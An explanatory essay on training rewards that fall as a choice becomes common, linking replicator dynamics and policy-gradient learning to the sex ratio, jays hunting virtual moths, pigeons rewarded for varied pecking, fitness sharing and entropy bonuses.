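# Training rewards that fall when a choice is repeated, and the mixtures of behaviour they produce

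## Why a reward for rare choices works like natural selection

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a language model or a program in a simulated maze, tries an option and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then makes well-rewarded choices more frequent. If each option's reward stays fixed, the agent tends to settle on one option. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* for a simple model in which an agent draws one of several set behaviours. In that model, when the rewards are constant and unequal, the share of every behaviour that earns a lower reward than the best one shrinks to zero.

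Some designers don't want an agent to favour one option, so they reward it less for choices it repeats. DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), a reward meant to make agents indifferent to when someone shuts them down, shrinks when an agent repeats a trajectory-length. Some rewards for language models are likewise smaller for answers that the model gives often. Such rewards can keep several options in use, in proportions that the designer may or may not have intended. Biologists have studied the same arrangement for more than a century in populations where a type does worse as it becomes common, and their mathematics predicts the proportions.

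Suppose an agent chooses between option A, which has a base reward of 1, and option B, which has a base reward of 0.6. The trainer subtracts 0.8 times the share of recent episodes in which the agent made the same choice. If the agent has recently chosen A 90% of the time, another A earns 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, while a B earns 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52. Training therefore moves the agent towards B, which raises the reward for A and lowers the reward for B. When the agent chooses A 75% of the time, both options earn 0.40 and training no longer favours either.

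An agent's policy is the set of probabilities, p_1 to p_k, with which it chooses among k options. With two options, A and B, the policy can be written as a single number p, the probability of choosing A. The rewards f_1(p) for A and f_2(p) for B are negatively frequency-dependent, meaning that each option earns less the more often the agent chooses it. A mixed equilibrium is a policy that gives more than one option positive probability and that the learning process has no tendency to leave. The equal-reward mixture is the policy at which every option in use earns the same expected reward, here p = 0.75.

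How the agent's choices change depends on the learning algorithm. A policy-gradient learner adjusts its choice probabilities directly, in the direction that raises reward. A value-based learner, such as Q-learning, estimates the reward from each option and uses those estimates to choose. Of the two, only policy-gradient learning is mathematically close to natural selection.

### Sons and daughters

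The sex ratio is the classic case of negative frequency dependence in biology. Ronald Fisher made the argument famous in 1930, but Gardner (2023), in *The rarer-sex effect*, traces it to Darwin. Darwin published a version in 1871 and then withdrew it, judging it "safer to leave its solution for the future". Karl Düsing worked out the arithmetic in the 1880s, and John Cobb put the argument into nearly its modern form in 1914.

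Düsing reasoned that because every child has one father and one mother, the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. Let there be x females, nx males and z offspring. A female then has z/x offspring on average and a male z/(nx), so a female has n times as many. If males outnumber females, parents with an inherited tendency to produce daughters will have more grandchildren than other parents, and the tendency spreads. As it spreads, females become less rare and the advantage shrinks, until it disappears when the sexes are equally common.

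Düsing also found that in a balanced population, a mother's expected number of grandchildren no longer depends on the sex of her children. A mother who has only sons does as well as one who has some of each. Likewise, in any mixture where all options earn the same reward, no individual earns more by mixing options than by sticking to one. The mixture is stable only because any option that becomes too common earns less.

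In Fisher's version of the result, selection equalises the total that parents invest in sons and in daughters, so parents produce more of whichever sex takes less to raise. Gardner points out that this is not generally true, because it implicitly assumes that a little extra investment brings the same return for either sex when the totals are equal. Suppose a son's success grows only with the square root of what his mother invests, while a daughter's grows in proportion. Gardner's formula then puts one third of the investment into sons. Selection equalises the return on the next unit invested in each sex. When the sex-ratio argument is applied to training an agent that chooses between options, the corresponding unit is one more choice of each option.

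### The replicator equation and the stability rule

The standard equation for such processes is the replicator equation. An option's share grows in proportion to its present share times the excess of its reward over the average:

dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − f̄), where f̄ = p_1 f_1 + … + p_k f_k.

With two options the average is p f_1 + (1 − p) f_2, so the excess of A's reward over it is (1 − p)(f_1 − f_2), and the equation becomes

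dp/dt = p(1 − p)[f_1(p) − f_2(p)].

*How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) uses this form for two genotypes, with fitness (roughly, the rate at which carriers of a genotype multiply) in place of reward. The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so only the sign of f_1 − f_2 determines whether the share rises or falls.

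The share stands still at p = 0, at p = 1 and wherever f_1 = f_2. Call such an interior point q. If f_1 − f_2 falls as p rises through q, then A pays better just below q and its share rises, while B pays better just above q and A's share falls. Both movements lead back, so q is stable. For a small deviation e = p − q the equation reduces to

de/dt = q(1 − q) D′(q) e,

where D′ is the slope of f_1 − f_2. A negative slope makes the deviation shrink exponentially. In the opening example f_1 − f_2 = 1.2 − 1.6p, so the slope is −1.6 and deviations from q = 0.75 shrink at the rate 0.75 × 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.3 per unit of time.

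The rule concerns the difference only. It does not require both rewards to fall with use: in Svensson and Connallon's example one genotype has constant fitness, and the mixture is stable all the same. Nor does a penalty on repetition guarantee a mixture. With f_1 = v_1 − cp and f_2 = v_2 − c(1 − p), the rewards meet at

q = 1/2 + (v_1 − v_2)/(2c),

which lies between 0 and 1 only if the gap in value is smaller than c. Had the trainer in the example subtracted 0.3 times the share and not 0.8, A would have paid more than B even for an agent that never chose anything else.

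If the trainer instead adds 0.8 times the share as a bonus for consistency, the difference becomes 1.6p − 0.4, and the two options earn equal rewards at p = 0.25. That mixture is unstable. An agent that starts slightly above it ends up choosing only A, and one that starts slightly below ends up choosing only B, although B is worth less. *Density games*, a study of populations whose total size can also change, finds that two strategies with equal growth rates are likewise bistable when each does better against its own kind, so the starting point determines which one wins. Equal rewards are therefore not enough to predict a lasting mixture, because A's advantage must also shrink as its share grows.

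Biologists often put the condition in terms of invasion. A mixture is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot invade it. *Why multilingual, and how to keep it* gives a definition that covers general payoff functions: let a small fraction of the population switch to any other mixture, and the incumbents must still earn strictly more than the newcomers, in the population that now contains both. For two options this amounts to requiring

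(q − p)[f_1(p) − f_2(p)] > 0

for every p close to q, which is the slope rule again in another form. With three or more options the two ideas come apart a little. An evolutionarily stable mixture always attracts nearby shares under the replicator equation, but some mixtures attract them without being evolutionarily stable.

### From population shares to one learner's probabilities

So far p has meant both the share of a type in a population and the probability that one agent picks an option. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this double meaning "population-policy equivalence". For some learning rules, the equivalence is exact in the limit of small steps.

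The easiest case to check by hand is a rule called cross-learning. After choosing an option and receiving a reward u between 0 and 1, the agent raises that option's probability by αu times the distance left to 1, and lowers the others in proportion. The constant α is the step size, which sets how far one update moves the policy. With probability p the agent picks A, and p then rises by αf_1(1 − p) on average. With probability 1 − p it picks B, and p falls by αf_2 p. The expected change is

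αp(1 − p)(f_1 − f_2),

the replicator equation times the step size. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out the theorem, which Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997: as α goes to zero the random process converges to the replicator path, over any fixed finite stretch of time.

Most policy-gradient learners work differently. They store a score for each option and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p = exp(s_1)/[exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)]. Suppose the algorithm takes both rewards as given at the moment of the update. The expected reward is then p f_1 + (1 − p) f_2 with f_1 and f_2 as plain numbers. Its slope with respect to s_1 is p(1 − p)(f_1 − f_2), and with respect to s_2 it is the negative of that. So the gap between the scores widens at twice this rate, and p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate at which the gap widens. Multiplying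 the two gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²(f_1 − f_2).

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives this law, multiplied by the step size, from REINFORCE, the textbook policy-gradient algorithm.

A variant called natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. For softmax scores, the rescaling cancels one factor of p_i. Each score then changes at the rate f_i − f̄, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly for any number of options, as Barzdukas and colleagues note. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) bases an update rule for neural networks on this fact. In *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) derive the same equation for a learner that adds up each option's rewards and applies softmax to the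 totals.

The psychologists Herrnstein and Vaughan proposed a related rule, melioration, based on animal behaviour. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* describes it as a process in which the share of choices changes at a rate that increases with the difference between the two options' reward rates.

With two options, all these rules have the same interior rest points with the same stability, because the sign of f_1 − f_2 alone determines which way the mixture moves. With three or more options, the sign of one difference no longer determines the direction, and a mixture could be stable under one rule and unstable under another. But when each option's reward depends only on its own share and falls as that share grows, an interior mixture with equal rewards is stable under both the plain and the natural gradient.

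Plain softmax gradient moves p at 2p(1 − p) times the replicator's speed. That factor is one half at an even split and about a fiftieth when one option is down to 1 percent. If an option has fallen to a probability of 0.001 and its reward stays 1 higher than the other's, it needs 6.9 units of time to climb back to one half under the replicator equation and about 506 under plain softmax gradient. The penalty on repetition may therefore seem, for a very long time, to have no effect on an agent that begins training with a strong habit.

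The extra factor also favours options that are already common. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when several options tie for best and others earn lower rewards, plain gradient ascent steadily increases the ratio of the more common tied options to the rarer ones, whereas the replicator equation keeps that ratio constant. Their result assumes constant rewards. Under negative frequency dependence, the more common option's reward falls as its share grows, which breaks the tie in favour of the rarer option.

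### Equal rewards and the largest total

It is tempting to suppose that a process which always shifts towards the better-paying option must end where the agent earns most. With frequency-dependent rewards it need not. In the opening example:

| Probability of A | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| 0.750 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
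| 0.900 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.304 |
| 1.000 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.200 |

The average reward peaks at p = 0.625. At that point A's reward is still 0.20 higher than B's, so learning keeps raising p until it reaches 0.75. An agent that starts from an even split ends with the same average reward it had at the start.

Differentiating the average reward R(p) = p f_1 + (1 − p) f_2 shows where the difference comes from:

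dR/dp = (f_1 − f_2) + [p f_1′ + (1 − p) f_2′].

The first term is the gain from moving a few choices from B to A at present rates. The second is the effect of the move on the rates themselves. Selection responds only to the first term, and so does a learner that takes rewards as given. Setting the first term to zero yields the equal-reward mixture. Setting the whole sum to zero yields the total-return maximum, the policy that earns the most reward summed over a whole series of episodes. For the linear reward f = v − cp the total-return maximum is

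p = 1/2 + (v_1 − v_2)/(4c),

only half as far from an even split as the equal-reward mixture. The two coincide when the options are equally valuable and separate as soon as they are not.

Population geneticists have known since the 1940s that natural selection need not maximise a population's mean fitness, and may lower it. Svensson and Connallon credit Sewall Wright with first observing this. In their example, genotype A has fitness V − ap, where p is A's share of the population, and genotype B has constant fitness V(1 − s). A's share is stable at Vs/a. Mean fitness rises until A reaches half that share, then falls. At the stable share it is back to V(1 − s), its value before A appeared.

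The gap between the stable population and the one with the highest total return can be much wider. Garrido-Merchán works through the hawk-dove game, a model of animals contesting a resource, with a prize of 2 and an injury penalty of 4. Total return is highest when all the animals are doves and each earns 1, but the stable population is half hawks and half doves, and each earns 0.5. Similarly, when the number of births depends on the number of mothers, a population with few males would grow faster, but selection still brings the sex ratio back to one half.

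Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved the corresponding result for a single chooser. Any algorithm that tries to maximize average reward, but ignores how its own past choices affect present rewards, settles where all the options it uses give the same average reward. In their example, the reward depends on the current choice and the one before it. An agent that chooses option 1 with probability p, independently each time, receives on average 1 − p for option 1 and 0.4 − 0.2p for option 2. These are equal at p = 0.75, where the agent averages 0.25 per choice. The best independent policy, p = 0.25, averages 0.45, and even always choosing option 2 gives 0.4. In simulation, an actor-critic (a policy-gradient learner that compares each reward with a running estimate of expected reward) settled at the equal-reward point, but Q-learning did not.

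Machine-learning researchers now study the same distinction in performative reinforcement learning, where an agent's policy alters its environment. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a performatively stable policy as one that is optimal in the environment it produces. When the policy changes only the reward for each option, an equal-reward mixture meets this definition as long as no unused option has a higher reward. A policy can meet the definition and still be unstable in the ordinary sense. The mixture at p = 0.25 under the consistency bonus does so, since any small push drives the agent away from it. A performatively optimal policy is one that maximises total return. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods, which hold the environment fixed during each round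 of optimisation, aim only for a performatively stable policy, which it calls suboptimal.

Whether the lost reward matters depends on why the designer chose the reward. A designer who penalises repetition to get a particular mixture may not care about the total reward. The practical difficulty is that two algorithms trained on the same reward can end at 0.75 and 0.625.

### Which assumptions survive the move to a single learner

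A large population changes smoothly because each birth or death hardly alters the shares. A learner gets the same smoothness only from many small updates. In the stochastic model of Russell and colleagues, the average movement of the scores is proportional to the step size, while the variance from random sampling is proportional to its square, so the average movement dominates when steps are small. Even then, the theorem of Börgers and Sarin covers only a fixed stretch of time, and chance can eventually take a learner somewhere the equation does not predict. If the steps are large, the learner can also overshoot the mixture. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (Avramopoulos, 2016) proves that evolutionarily stable states attract a learner that multiplies its choice weights according to reward, provided the step size is suitable. An unsuitable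 step size can even lead to chaotic behaviour.

In the population equations, payoffs depend on the current shares. A training reward usually depends on a count of past choices, and the policy may have changed by the time the count affects the reward. The equations approximate training well if the policy changes little over the period of the count.

Memory is a more serious problem. The equations assume that every choice is an independent draw, but an agent that can observe its last choice can base the next one on it. In Sakai and Fukai's task, an agent that alternates between the two options earns 0.6, more than any independent policy can. In a related task where the last two choices mattered, they gave an actor-critic the right record of earlier choices, and it reached the highest average reward available. A learner with such a record can account for the effect of past choices, because that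 effect is now part of the situation it observes. It may also stop randomising altogether. Alternation uses each option half the time, but anyone who knows the last choice can predict the next one, so it would not suit a designer who wanted unpredictable behaviour.

Something similar can happen without memory if the agent can tell different situations apart and the trainer counts choices across all of them. The agent could then choose A in every situation of one kind and B in every situation of the other. The same is true of Düsing's indifferent mothers, since the population needs as many sons as daughters but a single family need not have both.

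The mixture a learner reaches also depends on which rewards the algorithm credits to a choice. If each choice gets credit only for its own immediate reward, the learner leaves out the second term of dR/dp and moves toward the equal-reward mixture. If each choice also gets credit for the rewards of all later episodes in the series, the gradient includes how much a repetition reduces those rewards, and the learner moves toward the total-return maximum. In the model of Russell and colleagues, agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always earns c more within the round, but a pair stays together only if both cooperate. Cooperation never gains ground when only immediate rewards count, but with credit for later rounds it does so in a two-round game when b times the variance of cooperation rates in the population exceeds 2c, where b is the benefit of having a cooperative partner.

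Finally, the equations give each option a separate score, but in a neural network the scores share parameters. An update that makes one answer less likely can therefore make similar answers less likely too, even if the agent has rarely given them.

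## Jays that hunt common moths and pigeons fed for rare sequences

When a predator eats a disproportionately large share of the most common prey, prey that look different have an advantage. Biologists call this apostatic selection. If a bird ate each kind of moth in proportion to its numbers, every moth would face the same risk and being rare would not help.

*The Evolution of Virtual Ecology* (Kamil and Bond, 2001) describes an experiment, first published in 1998, in which six blue jays hunted images of moths on a computer screen. The moths were small grey triangles, hard to tell from the grainy background. A jay received food for pecking a moth, and if it saw none it could peck elsewhere to move on. There were 240 moths, 80 in each of three patterns, or morphs. The experimenters removed every moth that the jays detected and let the overlooked ones breed asexually until there were 240 again.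 The next day the jays hunted the new generation.

If all survivors breed equally and the jays detect a fraction d_i of morph i, its share p_i becomes

p_i′ = p_i (1 − d_i)/(1 − d̄)

in the next generation, where d̄ is the fraction of all moths that the jays detect. This is the replicator equation in steps of one generation, with survival in place of reward. The shares stop changing when the jays detect every morph equally often, and apostatic selection makes that mixture stable unless the shares overshoot.

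The three morphs soon approached the same abundances whatever numbers Kamil and Bond started with. Several times the experimenters reduced the most common morph and added to a rarer one, and each time the population returned to its earlier composition. One morph was harder to see than the others and settled at a higher number, because the jays detected it as often as the others only once it was more common. As an invented example, suppose the jays detect two of the morphs at a rate of 0.5 plus 0.6 times the morph's share of the population, and the third at 0.4 plus 0.6 times its share. The rates are equal when the population contains about 67 moths of each of the first two morphs and 107 of the third.

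Kamil and Bond then introduced new morphs in small numbers. The first spread until the jays learned to look for it, then fell back to about the level of two of the original three. The second was so well hidden that only two of the six jays learned to find it, even after fifty generations. The other four never penalised it for being common, so it took over the population, and the other morphs would have died out if the experimenters had not topped each of them up to five in every generation.

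### Search images

The usual explanation for the jays' bias is the search image, Luuk Tinbergen's 1960 proposal that finding the same prey several times in a row primes a bird to look for that appearance. To test this, Pietrewicz and Kamil showed jays photographs of tree trunks, half of which had a moth on them. In some blocks of trials all eight moths belonged to one species, and in others two species appeared in random order. The jays got better at finding moths during the single-species blocks but not during the mixed ones. In a later experiment with digital moths, jays were worse at spotting a new type after a run of another type if the new one was harder to see.

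Kamil and Bond point out that if birds only had to learn what a new prey looks like, their bias toward common prey would disappear once they knew every type, unless they quickly forgot the rare ones. A lasting mixture of prey types needs a lasting bias. A search image supplies one because it depends on what the bird has found recently, much as a trainer might count an agent's recent choices.

An experiment with three fixed patterns can show only that this kind of predation preserves variety. *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (Bond and Kamil, 2002) tested whether it also creates variety. Each moth had a digital chromosome that determined its wing pattern, with recombination and mutation. Four jays hunted three separate lines of 200 moths each for 100 generations, and all three lines started from the same fairly uniform ancestors. An overlooked moth was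 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average detected one.

The experimenters compared these lines with two sets of controls that ran without birds. In the first set, every moth had the same chance of breeding. In the second, hard-to-see moths had a breeding advantage about as strong as the jays had given them on average, regardless of how common their patterns were. An index of diversity rose from 0.27 to 0.53 in the jays' lines, and all three ended more diverse than the second set of controls. Only two ended more diverse than the first set, and in both of those jay lines diversity had jumped suddenly, apparently because a mutation affecting the brightness or contrast of the whole wing had spread. The comparison with the second set is therefore the firmer result.

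The moths in the jays' lines also became harder to see, but less so than the moths the computer had selected regardless of frequency. Bond and Kamil expected this, since a rare pattern can survive without being very well hidden.

The jays' accuracy rose and fell with a period of about ten generations. Bond and Kamil had seen similar swings in the 1998 experiment that followed the rise and fall of particular morphs. This probably happens because the jays concentrate on a few visual features until moths with those features become scarce, and then have to look for others.

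### When rarity is a disadvantage

The bias depends on how hard the food is to see. In the 2002 experiment, jays were more likely to miss a moth that differed from the last one they had found, but only if it was one of the best hidden. In an earlier experiment by Bond, pigeons feeding on beans and wheat scattered over gravel took a disproportionate share of the more common grain. On a plain grey background, where both grains were easy to see, the bias reversed.

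The advantage of being rare can also reverse when prey advertise that they taste bad. Thompson and Portugal (2025) review an experiment in which wild-caught birds attacked a higher percentage of warning-coloured prey when such prey were rare. Birds have to learn what the warning means, and a common pattern gives them more chances to learn it. Great tits that hunted wood tiger moths were likewise less likely to attack the more common form when it was red or white, though not when it was yellow. A mixture of two such forms would be unstable, because whichever became more common would also become safer.

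In the wild it is hard to tell whether rarity protects a type. Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, argues that biologists commonly misinterpret selection that favours rare types and credit it with diversity that other processes can explain. For instance, two types may persist because each does better in a different habitat, or a type may suffer from crowding as its absolute numbers grow, whatever its share of the population. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, agree that the mechanism is hard to identify but think it may be ubiquitous. The 1998 jay experiment avoids Brisson's objection because the experimenters held the total population at 240 and changed each type's share. A laboratory experiment cannot show how many wild species owe their variety to predators like these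 jays.

### Paying pigeons for rare behaviour

In pigeon experiments, psychologists set the frequency-dependent rule themselves, giving an individual bird food for doing what it had recently done rarely or least often.

Donald Blough applied such a rule in 1966 to the time between one peck and the next. If a bird pecks at random, with a chance of one half in each second, half its intervals will be shorter than a second, a quarter will last one to two seconds, and so on. Blough divided the intervals into 16 classes, narrow for short intervals and wide for long ones, so that a bird pecking at random would use all of them equally. A peck earned food only if the interval before it fell in the class the bird had used least over its last 150 pecks. The pigeons' intervals came close to the random distribution, although long intervals tended to follow long ones and short intervals tended to follow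 short ones.

Page and Neuringer (1985) used sequences of eight pecks on a left and a right key, which gives 256 possibilities. Under their "lag N" rule, a sequence earned food if it differed from every one of the last N. For a bird that draws each sequence independently, and draws sequence i with probability p_i, the chance that sequence i earns food is

f_i = (1 − p_i)^N.

This falls as the bird uses the sequence more, and it falls faster when N is large:

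| Share of trials with this sequence | Chance of food, lag 1 | Lag 5 | Lag 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 82.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.0% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 50.0% | 3.1% | almost 0 |

A bird that uses a favourite sequence on a tenth of its trials still collects food on most of those trials at lag 5, but almost never at lag 50. Nergaard and Holth (2020) report in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* that the percentage of different sequences rose as Page and Neuringer raised the requirement from lag 5 to lag 25, then fell slightly at lag 50.

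An earlier attempt by Barry Schwartz had failed because of an added requirement. His pigeons had to differ from their previous sequence, but each sequence also had to contain exactly four pecks on each key. The birds mostly repeated themselves and earned food on only 36% of trials. When Page and Neuringer simulated random pecking under the same conditions, it earned food even less often, on 29% of trials, because only 70 of the 256 possible sequences have four pecks on each key. When they dropped the four-and-four requirement, their pigeons varied and earned food on more than 90% of trials.

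Irregular rewards could themselves make a bird vary its pecking, since animals often try new things when food stops coming. Page and Neuringer therefore ran a yoked control. They recorded which trials ended with food while a bird was under the lag rule, and later gave the same bird food on the same trials whatever it pecked. The birds received the same amount of food at the same points in the session, but their pecking became more repetitive. Machado (1992) and others later confirmed the difference.

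Under a fixed lag, a bird that varies more also eats more, so the effect of the rule is confounded with the effect of the amount of food. Machado (1989) separated them with an adjustable lag. A sequence could produce food only if it had not occurred in the last N trials, and the program raised or lowered N according to the bird's recent performance so that about half of all trials ended with food. With the rate of food held constant, pigeons varied their sequences a lot under a demanding rule and less under a more lenient one. In 1992 Machado used a smoother rule, under which the probability of food fell continuously as a choice became more frequent. This is the pigeon schedule closest to the reward functions in the replicator equation.

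### Rotating instead of randomising

A bird that remembers its last few choices can earn more food than one that picks each sequence independently at random. Under lag 2, it can cycle through any three sequences in a fixed order and earn food every time, whereas a random chooser sometimes repeats a recent sequence by accident and gets no food. With 16 sequences to choose from, the random chooser earns food on 88% of trials.

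Animals do find such rotations when the rotations are short. Manabe and colleagues rewarded budgerigars for changing their song. The birds mainly alternated between two songs under lag 1 and used three under lag 2. Rats that had to avoid repeating their last interval between presses came to alternate long and short intervals.

Machado (1993) found that pigeons rotated through patterns of two pecks but not patterns of three. The birds pecked a left key (L) and a right key (R), and a peck was rewarded according to how rarely the bird had recently produced the pattern it completed. With two-peck patterns, the birds settled into the cycle RRLLRRLL. It contains RR, RL, LL and LR equally often, so no pattern becomes common, but each peck is predictable from the two before it. With three-peck patterns, the cycle RRRLRLLL would have worked equally well because it contains all eight patterns once,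 but the pigeons did not find it and pecked more or less at random.

Rotation soon becomes impractical for longer windows. At lag 50, a bird would need to remember a cycle of 51 sequences, or 408 pecks, to collect all the food, while random pecking collects 82% of it. Page and Neuringer also tested for memory by lengthening the sequence from four to six and then eight pecks under a lag 3 rule. Longer sequences should be harder for a bird that remembers what it did but easier for one that pecks at random, because there are more possible sequences and so fewer accidental repeats. The expected success rate for random pecking rises from 82% to 95% and then 99%, and the pigeons' success rate also rose.

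Experiments with forced pauses between responses support the same conclusion. Neuringer trained one group of rats to repeat a fixed sequence of four lever presses and another to vary their sequences under lag 5. When the pauses grew longer than about six seconds, the rats that had to repeat made many more mistakes, presumably because they lost their place. The rats that had to vary did better with pauses than without. In an experiment by Morris that Nergaard and Holth describe, pigeons pecking freely under a lag 2 rule met the requirement on fewer than 32% of trials, while those that had to wait two seconds after each peck met it on about 75%. Random pecking would have met it on 88%, so even the pigeons that waited repeated themselves more than chance would predict.

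Rotating through the options satisfies the rule as well as choosing at random does, and it earns more reward when the window of recent choices is short. A designer who wants unpredictable choices therefore has to use a window too long for the learner to track, or keep the learner from observing its earlier choices, as DReST does.

### Whether the birds learn to vary

Psychologists disagree about what the pigeons learn. Neuringer holds that reward can strengthen variability directly, just as it can strengthen the force or speed of a peck, and that animals have an internal source of randomness. Machado holds that reward need only act on individual sequences, which weaken when they are frequent and stop earning food, and strengthen when they are rare and earn it. This process, which is the replicator equation applied to each sequence separately, never stops, so the mixture persists.

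Nergaard and Holth side with Machado. They argue mainly that varying does not respond to reward as other rewarded behaviour does. Delaying the food disrupts a sequence that an animal has learned to repeat but hardly affects varying. When animals must succeed several times before they are fed, those rewarded for varying vary less as the food gets closer, whereas those rewarded for repeating a sequence become more accurate. Neuringer replies to findings like the one on delay that a random process does not depend on memory, so disrupting memory should not affect it. This reply is reasonable, but it explains the effect of delay better than the effect of approaching food. Nergaard and Holth also treat the advantage of longer sequences as evidence against Neuringer, though it follows from the arithmetic of random pecking whichever side is right.

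Machado (1997) suggested an even simpler explanation, that variety might be a by-product of learning to switch keys. Pigeons earned food for any sequence of eight pecks in which they changed keys at least once, or at least twice in another group. They could have kept repeating one such sequence, but their sequences varied considerably. Galizio tested this explanation with four-peck sequences in *Mechanisms Underlying Reinforced Behavioral Variability* and found that pigeons varied more when food depended on variety than when it depended on switching. The difference remained when both rules rewarded the same proportion of sequences, and it appeared in birds with no earlier training. Switching therefore does not explain all of the variety, though it may explain some.

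Pigeons may also vary their behaviour without any rule that rewards variety. In 2026 Scientific American's *Chaotic pigeons are helping redefine what we know about learning* reported on an experiment by Edward Wasserman and colleagues, who gave pigeons five coloured buttons and a treat after any five pecks. The researchers expected each bird to settle into a routine, but none did. Schwartz's pigeons had settled on one favourite sequence when any sequence with four pecks on each key earned food. In that task, however, a fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food, which made a safe routine more valuable. Because variety without a rule differs so much between tasks, varied behaviour alone is poor evidence that a frequency-dependent reward has worked. Showing that it has worked requires a comparison such as Page and Neuringer's yoked birds.

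Pigeons can learn when to vary. Page and Neuringer trained them to repeat one sequence when the keys were blue and to vary when the keys were red, and the birds reversed their behaviour when the experimenters swapped the colours. Souza and Abreu-Rodrigues (2010) required pigeons either to vary or to repeat, then had them choose between a white and a green key. The correct key depended on which requirement the birds had just faced. They learned to choose correctly, so they could tell the two requirements apart. This gives Neuringer some support, although a bird could also pass the test by noticing whether it had just produced one of the familiar sequences.

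If animals and people learn variety as a general habit, it should carry over to options that the experimenter never rewarded. Machado's account gives no reason to expect this. The evidence is mixed. Holman, Goetz and Baer rewarded preschool children for making each pen drawing different from the others. The children's paintings also became more varied, but the things they built from wooden blocks and Lego did not. Eisenberger and colleagues paid schoolchildren to think of unusual uses for everyday objects and found that they later drew more unusual pictures. The effect disappeared when the study was repeated with one experimenter doing the training and another giving the test.

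## Fitness sharing and entropy bonuses: how the shape of the penalty sets the mixture

Page and Neuringer's pigeons earned the same food for every sequence that was new enough. In training, options usually differ in value, so a penalty on common choices has to offset the difference. How often the agent chooses each option depends on the shape of the penalty. If option A is worth 3 and option B is worth 1, a reasonable-looking penalty can lead an agent to choose A 75% of the time, 88% of the time or always.

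### Dividing a reward among similar solutions

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. In each generation it copies candidates with higher scores, or fitness, more often, then mutates and recombines the copies. Gan and Warwick explain in *A Variable Radius Niching Technique for Speciation in Genetic Algorithms* that the population ends up at a single solution even when others are equally good, because chance differences in copying accumulate.

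David Goldberg and Jon Richardson developed the best-known remedy, fitness sharing, in 1987 from an idea of John Holland's. It makes similar candidates share their fitness. Sareni and Krähenbühl describe the procedure in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (1998). The algorithm scores a candidate's similarity to every member of the population. The score is 1 for an identical candidate and 0 for one beyond a chosen distance, and it usually falls linearly in between. The algorithm then divides the candidate's fitness by the sum of these scores, called the niche count.

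Suppose the population consists of copies of k solutions, none of them similar to another. The niche count of solution i is then its share p_i times the population size, so its reward is proportional to v_i/p_i, where v_i is its original fitness. At the equal-reward mixture this ratio is the same for every solution, which gives

p_i = v_i/(v_1 + … + v_k).

With values of 3 and 1, the shares are 75% and 25%. This is the intended result. *A Niched Pareto Genetic Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization* (Horn, Nafpliotis and Goldberg, 1994) describes the goal as giving each peak (a solution better than its neighbours) a share of the population proportional to its height.

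If the algorithm copies candidates in proportion to their reward, a solution's expected share of the next generation is proportional to p_i × v_i/p_i = v_i. Its present share cancels out, so the population should reach the mixture in one generation from any start that includes every solution. A small population may lose some solutions by chance. Sareni and Krähenbühl used a test function with five peaks, the highest 1.00 and the lowest 0.25. In a population of 30, the lowest peak should hold about two candidates, and independent random draws would miss it in about one generation out of nine. Two common selection methods did lose peaks in populations of this size. A third method did better because it spaces its draws evenly, which keeps numbers close to their expected values.

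Tournament selection, one of the methods that lost peaks, picks two candidates at random and copies the one with the higher reward, however small the difference. Horn and colleagues warn that naively combining tournaments with sharing makes the population fluctuate chaotically. In the example, when A's share is 74%, A has a slightly higher reward than B and wins every contest between them, so its expected share jumps to 93%. B then has the higher reward and wins every contest, so A's share falls to 87%, 76% and 57% before jumping back to 82%. Horn and colleagues avoided this by calculating niche counts from the partly filled next generation, so that a solution's reward falls as soon as it gains copies.

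Under sharing, option i contributes p_i × v_i/p_i = v_i to the average reward whatever its share, so the average is 4 at every mixture that uses both A and B and falls only if one of them drops out. A learner that takes the rewards as given moves to 75% and 25%, but a learner that also gets credit for its effect on later rewards has no tendency to move there from an even split, or from 99% and 1%. A single agent's rewards can also be very uneven. If it chooses B once in a thousand times, it receives 1,000 for that choice.

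### The entropy bonus

Reinforcement-learning researchers often add an entropy bonus to the reward so that an agent does not settle on one option too early. The entropy of a policy,

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_k ln p_k),

is zero when the agent always chooses the same option, and reaches its maximum, ln k, when it chooses all k options equally often. The trainer multiplies the entropy by a constant τ, called the temperature, and adds it to the average reward. Because entropy is the average of −ln p_i over the agent's choices, the sum equals the average of

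f_i = v_i − τ ln p_i.

An entropy bonus for the whole policy is therefore also a reward for each choice, which falls as the agent makes that choice more often. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) defines the reward in this form. With τ = 1, an option the agent chooses half the time earns an extra 0.69, and one it chooses 1% of the time earns an extra 4.6.

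Setting f_i equal to the same number for every option, and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

p_i = exp(v_i/τ)/[exp(v_1/τ) + … + exp(v_k/τ)].

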